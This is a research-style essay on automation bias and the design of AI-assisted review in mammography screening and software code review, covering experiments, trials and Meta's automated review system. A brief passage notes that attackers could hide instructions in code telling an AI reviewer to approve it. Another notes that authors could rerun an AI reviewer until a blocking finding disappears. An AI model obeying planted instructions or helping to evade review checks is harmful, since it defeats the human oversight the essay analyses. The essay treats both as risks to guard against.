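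A process can improve greatly even when h is low, if the AI makes few mistakes. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that AI help raised readers' scores from 68.9% to 90.0% on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing earns 50%. Yet when the AI missed an abnormality, readers agreed with it 70% of the time, so h was 30%.

Experience matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. A company that tests an AI reviewer with its senior engineers could therefore overestimate h for everyone else.

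None of these experiments measured h among software engineers working under a mandate, so their values are not safe to copy. They do show that a fall of 15 percentage points is plausible. In the 1,000-item example, that would take h from 70% to 55%. The total number of missed faults would still drop from 30 to 18.9, but missed contextual faults would rise from 12 to 16.2. Before making the AI review compulsory, an organisation should decide whether it would accept more missed contextual faults in return for fewer missed faults overall, and then measure its own h on faults that its AI reviewer is known to miss.

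## Choosing whether reviewers see the AI's findings first

The share of the AI's misses that people catch, h, depends partly on when reviewers see the AI's findings. An organisation can show them before the reviewer starts reading, let the reviewer ask for them, or hold them back until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Automatic review of pull requests tends to put the findings first without anyone choosing that order. Cloudflare's AI reviewer, for example, has probably commented before a colleague opens the change.

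Whether reviewers see the AI's findings first matters only if a person still reads the work and the AI has findings left to show. If the author has already fixed the problems the AI found in a pre-review, the step that developers rated most helpful, the reviewer never sees them.

### How seeing the findings first narrows the search

A reviewer without AI has to search for faults by deciding where to look, working out what the code should do and noticing where it does something else. A reviewer who opens a change and sees six AI comments has the easier job of deciding whether each comment is right. They read enough of the code around each one to judge it, and by the sixth they have used much of the time they had set aside and have a substantial list of faults to send to the author. The remaining code appears to have passed the AI's review, so they skim it. Without meaning to check less, they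 have hardly searched for anything the AI did not report. A second reviewer who starts from the same comments will probably look in the same places, and so will add less than they should.

Researchers have observed some of this by tracking the eyes of people reading breast X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment published in July 2026, in which ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

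The readers' gaze changed only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed. That seems too little to explain such a large fall. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, and the round with AI always came second, so the size of the fall may be different in ordinary screening.

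A narrower search can also improve a review. In a 2025 experiment, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that their overall accuracy rose across 150 women's examinations, half of which showed cancer. Reviewers gain from looking where the AI points when it marks the right places, but the narrower search does harm in the cases it misses.

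### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect on code review. They planted 48 known errors in six small programs, each of which had a Java and a Python version. The errors ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to faulty logic. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, carried out 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

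In one condition the developers had no AI review. In another they started from a review that GPT-4 had written. The last condition simulated a perfect AI reviewer. The researchers wrote comments identifying every seeded error, had GPT-4 rephrase them, and told the developers that the review was automatic. Developers who received a review could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.

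| | No AI review | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded errors found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

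The developers kept most of the issues GPT-4 reported. Tufano and colleagues put the average at 89%, although the paper's average counts, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, give 81%. The finished reviews were longer and listed more problems than the reviews people wrote alone, but they included no more of the seeded errors.

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded errors on average, and the reviews that developers completed from them contained a median of 50%. Comparing a mean with a median gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that developers found about 8 of every 58 errors that GPT-4 had missed. That puts h at around 14%, whereas similar developers working alone found about half of all the errors. Part of the gap probably arises because GPT-4 missed the harder errors. Tufano and colleagues also blame the narrowed search, and the locations of the developers' comments support this explanation.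 On a Java program that converts numbers, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised only three.

Two outside developers rated how serious the issues were, from 1 to 3. The seeded errors averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found on their own 1.8, and the other issues that GPT-4 raised 1.6. In one comment, GPT-4 called a method's logic sound but suggested explaining it, though the code was already fairly clear. It missed a bug that made a conversion to hexadecimal use base 8 instead of 16. Reviewers who saw the AI's review first therefore reported more of the minor issues but not more of the serious ones.

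Showing the findings first did not save time either. Even with a complete and correct list, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when they wrote a review from scratch. The differences in total time were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that AI review slows people down, but it also does not support the usual argument that showing the findings first saves time.

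The experiment was small, as its authors acknowledge, and its programs had at most 528 lines. GPT-4 is also far behind the models that companies use in 2026. But current AI reviewers still leave a lot for people to find. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark published in November, has 584 test cases built around known defects, and the best systems caught about a third of the defects. That rate cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's 42%, which came from much smaller programs. The two openly documented set-ups in the benchmark also could not run the code, and doing so might have improved their results.

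In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known defects. This is a concern when findings are shown first, because a reviewer who has learned that the comments are good will be inclined to trust the tool despite the defects it misses. The benchmark tested AI reviewers on their own, so it does not show whether developers still narrow their search as they did with GPT-4. The 2026 mammography experiment suggests that newer tools can have the same effect, at least in another field.

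### Wrong advice, experience and time pressure

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment described earlier, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with supposed AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, even the very experienced were right less than half the time, and the moderately experienced were right 24.8% of the time, little better than the inexperienced.

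*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these figures do not transfer directly to practice, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 misleading cases unaided.

Experience may help people reject an AI's false alarms but do little to help them catch the faults it misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Inexperienced readers called certain harmless scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on them. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both conditions. Each group did only 30 readings per condition. In the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, experienced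 readers did much worse on cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can examine a false alarm and reject it, but has no finding to examine when the AI misses a fault.

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, published in 2026, used a real model and added time pressure. Its 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with the model's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one form of genetic testing requires.

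Of the 560 judgements made with the AI, 38 (the 7% mentioned earlier) went from right to wrong after wrong advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after correct advice. The estimates still moved closer to the truth on average, so a process can become more accurate overall while losing correct decisions at the threshold that matters. The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. However, nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

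People abandoned correct judgements in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participants' own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 when there was no countdown. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. This pull towards a figure that someone has already seen, called anchoring, was weaker among participants with more years in the profession.

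Showing the AI's findings first is probably riskiest in teams with the longest queues, which are also the most eager for help. Asking reviewers whether they feel confident will not reveal the problem, because participants were more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident with it also relied on it more.

### Showing findings on request

Reviewers can search in their own way if the AI helps only when asked. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with showing reviewers the AI's findings first. Ten employees at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each reviewed two real pull requests with a tool built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. For one, the AI gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they began. For the other, it only answered questions.

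Most participants preferred to see the AI's findings first, especially for large changes and unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask the AI questions when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review. One participant saw the appeal of getting the findings first but feared being "a bit colored" by them and missing something else. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues did not count the faults that people found, so their trial does not show which order works better.

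On-request review can also undermine a mandate. Reviewers are unlikely to ask about a fault they do not suspect, and the most confident ones may ask nothing, just as confident engineers don't use a voluntary tool. If the rule requires an AI review but lets the reviewer ignore it, the AI may find a serious fault that nobody reads about. A workable version would let reviewers choose when to open the findings but require them to do so before approving the change.

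Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can rely on its advice, for example by making them ask for the advice or wait while it loads. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research in which such measures reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but took more time. It also reports that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found less reliance on wrong advice when people had to decide before seeing it. Other experiments with that order found only marginal gains or no difference. These studies mostly tested members of the public, who may respond differently from professionals doing their own job.

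### Asking for a judgement first

Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the conclusions of an older machine-learning system alongside each image. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before they could see the system's conclusions.

When the AI flagged an abnormality, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the abnormalities experts disagree about least, those who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Because the AI was usually right, and more accurate than the radiologists, judging first did not improve accuracy overall. With so few participants, differences this small could be due to chance.

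More importantly, people changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Some of this reluctance was justified, because only about half of the AI's flags were correct. But it points to the main danger of having people judge first, which is that they keep to their own judgement even when the AI is right.

In the 1,000-item example, suppose reviewers judge first and keep h at 70%, but then act on only 5% of the AI's correct findings that they had missed themselves. About 29 faults get through, compared with 30 without any AI and 12.6 if they act on every correct finding. That is no better than showing the findings first and letting h fall to 30%. Reviewers may be more willing to accept a specific fault in code, which they can often confirm by running a test. Still, a mandate that delays the findings should require reviewers to answer each one, so that they can't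 just close the list.

A recorded judgement is also worth little if the reviewer hasn't investigated before making it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

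Researching the questions made the freelancers surer of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The bias persisted among later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. The freelancers' final accuracy was 73–74%, no better than GPT-4's 75%. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, though a group of ten is too small to support firm conclusions.

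The freelancers gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, but most knew too little about the subjects to do more than guess. They only really investigated afterwards, when they already had an answer to confirm. A code reviewer who clicks "no problems" after thirty seconds and then opens the AI's findings is in the same position. The rule should require something reviewers can't produce without looking for problems, such as draft comments or a short note on how the change could fail.

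In a separate experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had half the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These participants did better on questions where the AI's own answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall. An AI reviewer could similarly give the best case against each of its findings. This might help with commission errors but not with faults the AI never noticed, and it would give human reviewers more to read.

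### Letting the AI comment on the reviewer's draft

The AI can also check the review instead of the work, which is another way to keep the reviewer's judgement independent. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this at ICLR 2025, a large AI research conference where volunteers review submitted papers. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send them private comments. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

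One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The AI pointed out that the paper appeared to give results for one Llama model and asked what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer then asked instead about a newer version of Llama on a particular dataset.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for this treatment, and 18,946 received comments. The AI classified most of the other selected reviews as needing none. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Reviewers adopted about 12,200 of the nearly 70,000 comments. Selected reviews grew by an average of 14 words more than the others, and those revised after receiving comments grew by 80 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version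 in 89% of pairs, although these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the AI's comments. Authors' replies to selected reviews were also 6% longer. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

The comments did not noticeably push reviewers towards a verdict. Average score changes were similar in both groups, and acceptance rates did not differ significantly (32.3% for papers with selected reviews and 30.8% for papers without). AI that helps to write the review may have more influence. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers. But those reviewers had chosen to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

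In a trial by Thakkar and colleagues, over a quarter of reviewers improved a finished review when an AI prompted them, though they were not required to. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, and they did not measure whether reviewers found more errors in the papers. A software company could copy the method by having the AI ask the reviewer which input triggers a bug they describe, or which part of a design confuses them. The company would still need a separate step to show reviewers the faults they had missed.

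### Whether judging first costs too much

Reviewers may object that judging first is slow and feels like taking an exam. The evidence on time is mixed. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they judged first or saw the AI's findings first, though individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Other forms of cognitive forcing took longer. But starting from the AI's findings may not be faster, since developers who started from GPT-4's review took no less time than those who worked alone. Tufano and colleagues recommend using AI review only after a manual inspection, and accept that this will not save time.

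Resentment of having to judge first is better documented. Radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful, and said it improved their speed and confidence less, than those who saw its conclusions from the start. The WirelessCar employees mostly wanted the findings upfront. People who dislike the rule can satisfy it with a token judgement. The extra step then takes time without producing an independent search.

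One compromise is to show reviewers the AI's summary first and its findings later. Much of what the WirelessCar employees liked about the upfront version was the summary, which described what a large change did. One of them suggested reading the summary, looking for problems on their own, and then asking the AI for any others. This leaves most of the search to the reviewer. A summary can still mislead, for instance by repeating the author's mistaken idea of what the code should do, so the reviewer should also read the original request.

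The organisation can also require reviewers to make their own judgement first only where a missed contextual fault would do serious harm, such as in changes to payments or access controls, and show the AI's findings first on routine work. If one change in ten needs a judgement first, and that adds ten minutes to each, review takes an average of one minute longer per change. Applying the rule to a small random sample of other changes as well would show what reviewers find before the AI helps them, which is hard to learn if the findings always come first.

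## Deciding whether AI may replace a reader or select what people read

An organisation short of reviewers may want AI to replace one reader or to choose which work people read at all. Breast screening offers the best evidence on both, because many programmes already have two radiologists read every X-ray, and researchers can count the cancers that each arrangement finds.

### Why two radiologists read the same X-ray

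European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, or breast X-ray, so that fewer cancers are missed. In Germany, they first read it independently. If either finds it suspicious, the two discuss it with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the part of Sweden where the main AI trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict, so the two readings are less independent.

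The second reading of a mammogram finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an analysis that put the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 or so extra readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Even with two readers, the German programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The second reader is therefore the obvious one to replace, since the second reading takes so much labour and another person reads the image anyway.

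### Software that marked the image

The first widely used software, computer-aided detection (CAD), assisted radiologists rather than replacing them. It used older pattern-recognition methods to mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided what to do about each mark. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising tests on selected images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 they used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The payment seems to have had much the same effect as a mandate.

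CAD performed poorly in later studies of ordinary practice. The first large comparison, published in 2007, covered 43 American screening centres, seven of which installed CAD between 1998 and 2002. Afterwards, radiologists at those seven recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer they correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were only 156 cancers in the CAD period, so the rise could easily be chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Across all 43 centres, overall accuracy was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised in NEJM Clinician, found a much smaller fall in specificity, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change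 in sensitivity.

Lehman and colleagues looked at 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, with or without computer-aided detection (CAD). Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the tool does not explain the result.

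More worrying, the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this is a subgroup, and the radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. But the result fits the earlier experiment, in which readers with CAD recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. By 2015 the United States was spending over $400 million a year on CAD.

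*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial published in 2008, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two. This fits poorly with the American results, though how carefully people use the tool may differ between a randomised trial and ordinary practice.

### Software that sorts the cases

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) gave software a bigger role. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a deep-learning system. Transpara scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The radiologists could see every score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the scan first without the system's marks and then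 with them. They were also told to recall the 1% of women the system rated as highest risk, unless the AI was obviously wrong.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, in the control group. The AI group used 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692, and did not have significantly more false alarms.

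Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

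The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 versus 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Some were presumably dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have needed treatment.

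It's also hard to say why MASAI succeeded where CAD had failed, because the trial tested several changes together. Transpara is a better detector than CAD, and it marked only about 30% of scans, whereas CAD often put several marks on an ordinary one. But the trial also changed who read which scans, and radiologists were told the risk in advance and had a rule for the riskiest cases.

### Whether the radiologists still looked carefully

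MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with this AI can do the work of two on most scans, but much weaker evidence about how carefully that radiologist searched. Lång and colleagues' interim analysis, which covered 39,996 women in the AI group, shows why it is difficult to judge that care from the trial.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
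|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would find about one cancer per 100 hours of reading low-scoring scans. If the radiologists had skimmed those scans and missed all six cancers in them, the AI group would still have had 238 cancers found, against 203 in the control group. The number of cancers found at screening is therefore almost useless as a measure of how carefully radiologists read the low-scoring scans. Interval cancers are a better measure because they may include overlooked tumours, but they also include tumours that nobody could have seen.

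Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's risk scores, expecting them to be less inclined to recall low-risk women and more inclined to recall high-risk ones. They were using the same bias that makes it risky to show reviewers the AI's findings first, and this works as long as the scores are right. They also warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in the trial had over five years' experience in breast imaging, but radiologists who train with the scores always on the screen may not search images as well.

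### A German study in which radiologists chose

The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), is closer to everyday use. It followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan. A deep-learning system tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the system rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed them the area and prompted them to reconsider. The alert came only after the radiologist's own verdict, so it could not influence their first search. Radiologists saw it on 2,233 scans and accepted it on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

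The estimated detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls. The raw rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the difference comes from a statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues made the correction because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and could see its "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the normal scans with the AI and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Their checks support the correction, but a randomised trial would not have depended on it.

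PRAIM also gives a hint about vigilance. The system scored the control group's scans too, but those radiologists didn't see the result as they read. Among scans the system classified as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans in the control group (about 23 per 100,000) and 20 in 154,891 in the AI group (about 13 per 100,000). The "normal" tag may have made radiologists look less carefully. But the cancer counts are tiny, radiologists had chosen which scans went into each group, and both groups sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference, which suggests that radiologists weren't skimming the tagged scans. Within the AI group, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 on those the system left unclassified, but this may be because normal scans are quicker to read.

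Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with the 17.6% observed. Nobody has tried this in the study's clinics. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as before, even with most of the easy ones gone.

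A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a design that avoids much of the vigilance problem. The AI acted as a separate reader, and the radiologists could not see its results, so it could not weaken their search. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Someone still had to weigh the two opinions when the radiologist and the AI differed.

### Code that no person reads

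At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI and PRAIM, but Meta lets some code through with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that pull requests per developer had risen by 51% in a year and that the amount of code in each had roughly doubled, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to clear the safest pull requests automatically.

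Fixed rules first exclude pull requests that involve open-source code, code under financial-reporting controls or anything that needs a special review. A human author must also belong to an on-call rota. A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for AI tasks with a good safety record. Each part of Meta can adjust these limits, and one has set its limit for automated changes so loosely that the risk score hardly affects which ones qualify.

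A language model then reads the code and sorts each edit into safe types, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and risky ones. Its confidence score must be at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. AI-written changes that pass enter the codebase after a delay, during which a human reviewer can still reject them. Human authors can release theirs immediately, with a review afterwards unless the change also passes a stricter test. Mechanical edits from a program Meta has already vetted skip the language model.

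RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed the released changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth as high. Most of the gap may come from sorting changes by risk, so these ratios don't prove that AI review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate more than 13 times lower than the flagged changes, even with no change in how anyone reviewed them.

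A better test would compare low-risk changes that RADAR cleared with similar ones that people reviewed. Meta could do this by sending a random few per cent of eligible changes to human reviewers. The closest evidence it offers is a brief note about the incidents, which seems to mean that experts examined each one and thought a human reviewer would not have caught it. Adams and colleagues also conclude that relaxing the risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did no harm, but their safety figures combine the periods before and after. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The changes probably did close much faster, but it is unclear by how much.

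Meta is also using AI to choose what people read within a change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that ranks the few passages of a pull request that most need a person's attention. Spotlight did better than Meta's existing AI reviewer at telling which changes contained a real problem. But the benchmark left out problems that nobody could detect from the changed code, and it took its correct answers from human reviewers' comments. It therefore can't show how often Spotlight steers people away from those problems, or from ones the original reviewers missed.

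### The dispute over ending human review

Monperrus (2026) goes much further in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that coding agents can now do everything people want from code review (finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes), and do it faster and more cheaply. He thinks having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and so approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives the organisation only an appearance of assurance. He proposes that a second, independent agent review the code, with a person called in only when an agent is unsure or the risk is high.

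Monperrus's criticism of nominal approval is the strongest part of his argument, and it fits the company where reviewers with a doubled load increasingly approved changes without comment. His evidence that agents can take over is weaker. He did no new experiment and relies heavily on agents' success at fixing reported problems, which is a different skill from noticing unreported ones. In the tests described earlier, even the best AI reviewers missed most of the known faults.

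Monperrus addresses several objections himself. An AI may silently approve code that it has misunderstood, so he suggests requiring several agents to agree. That helps less if they share blind spots, as language models tend to in code review. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code that tell the AI to approve it, and he accepts that nobody has fully solved this. He thinks teams should settle questions of design and ethics in design documents and requirements instead of checking each change for them. But in a survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of developers said authors now discuss design with them less before submitting code, while 20% disagreed. For some teams, review may therefore be the first chance to discuss design.

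He also keeps human review for new architecture, high-risk changes, code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is broader than it looks because it includes code that calculates correctly but applies the wrong tax. An agent that has never seen the tax rule may have no reason to ask for human help.

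Others want to keep people in charge of every change. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of all pull requests for reasons of security and human responsibility. Such a rule prevents an organisation from quietly replacing its reviewers with AI. But it doesn't give those reviewers more time, so if they have too much to review, they could end up giving the empty approvals that Monperrus describes.

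### When replacement is more honest than an approval

The formula for missed faults can help decide individual cases. In the 1,000-item example, even inattentive reviewers, with an h of 30%, stop about 11 of the contextual faults that the AI leaves, but only about 2 of the routine ones. Removing even inattentive reviewers therefore lets through few extra faults where only routine faults are likely, but many more where contextual faults are likely.

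An approval is nominal when h is close to zero, because the reviewer has no time to look, doesn't understand the work or can't refuse it. Dropping such an approval loses almost no protection and corrects a false record. That record is itself harmful if authors, auditors and customers take more risks because they believe someone has checked. It is more honest to write "AI reviewed this change and no person did", name the rule that allowed it, and keep the AI's approval separate from any human one. The financial technology startup described earlier instead had a platform that recorded agents' approvals under engineers' names.

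Removing a nominal approval may be honest, but it doesn't make the work safe, so the organisation should first find out why reviewers catch so little. If experienced reviewers with enough time also find almost nothing in that type of change, AI can replace them. If they find serious faults once they have time to look, the approval is nominal because of the workload, and removing it would leave those faults unchecked. The organisation should then waive human review of safer work, such as spelling corrections, and spend the time saved on changes where people do find faults. Where a law or contract requires a person's judgement, the organisation has to pay for that time or release less work.

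## Choosing how strongly the AI can block work

Where a person still decides whether to release work, the organisation has to settle what happens when the AI reports a fault and that person wants to go ahead anyway. If they can dismiss findings too easily, faulty work gets through. If they can't dismiss them at all, the AI's mistakes hold up good work. The options, from weakest to strongest, are:

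| Strength | What the user must do | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive note | Nothing | Not reading it |
| Soft stop | Close the warning | Closing it unread |
| Soft stop with a required reason | Type or choose a reason, then proceed | Typing a space or choosing any reason on the list |
| Hard stop with release | Change the work or get someone else to release it | Entering false details that avoid the block, or asking a colleague who releases everything |
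| Absolute block | Change the work, because nobody can release it | Doing the work outside the system |

An author could also get around a block by rerunning the AI reviewer until the finding disappears, because a language model's comments can vary between runs. A blocking finding should therefore stay open until someone fixes the fault or releases the work, even if a later run doesn't repeat it.

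These names are not standard. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, and a single click may be enough to answer it. An auditor should try to get past a block instead of relying on the vendor's name for it.

Passive notes are the least disruptive option, but the evidence for them is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found positive results in every study of passive alerts, but none was a randomised trial.

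### Making people respond

One way to strengthen a passive note is to require people to answer it. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with anti-inflammatory painkillers, which increase its bleeding risk. Between August 2006 and December 2007, they randomly assigned 1,963 hospital clinicians to one of two fixed-rule alerts: a commercial product's passive message, or a customised alert that asked for a "reason for override", according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Warfarin and Non Steroidal Anti Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

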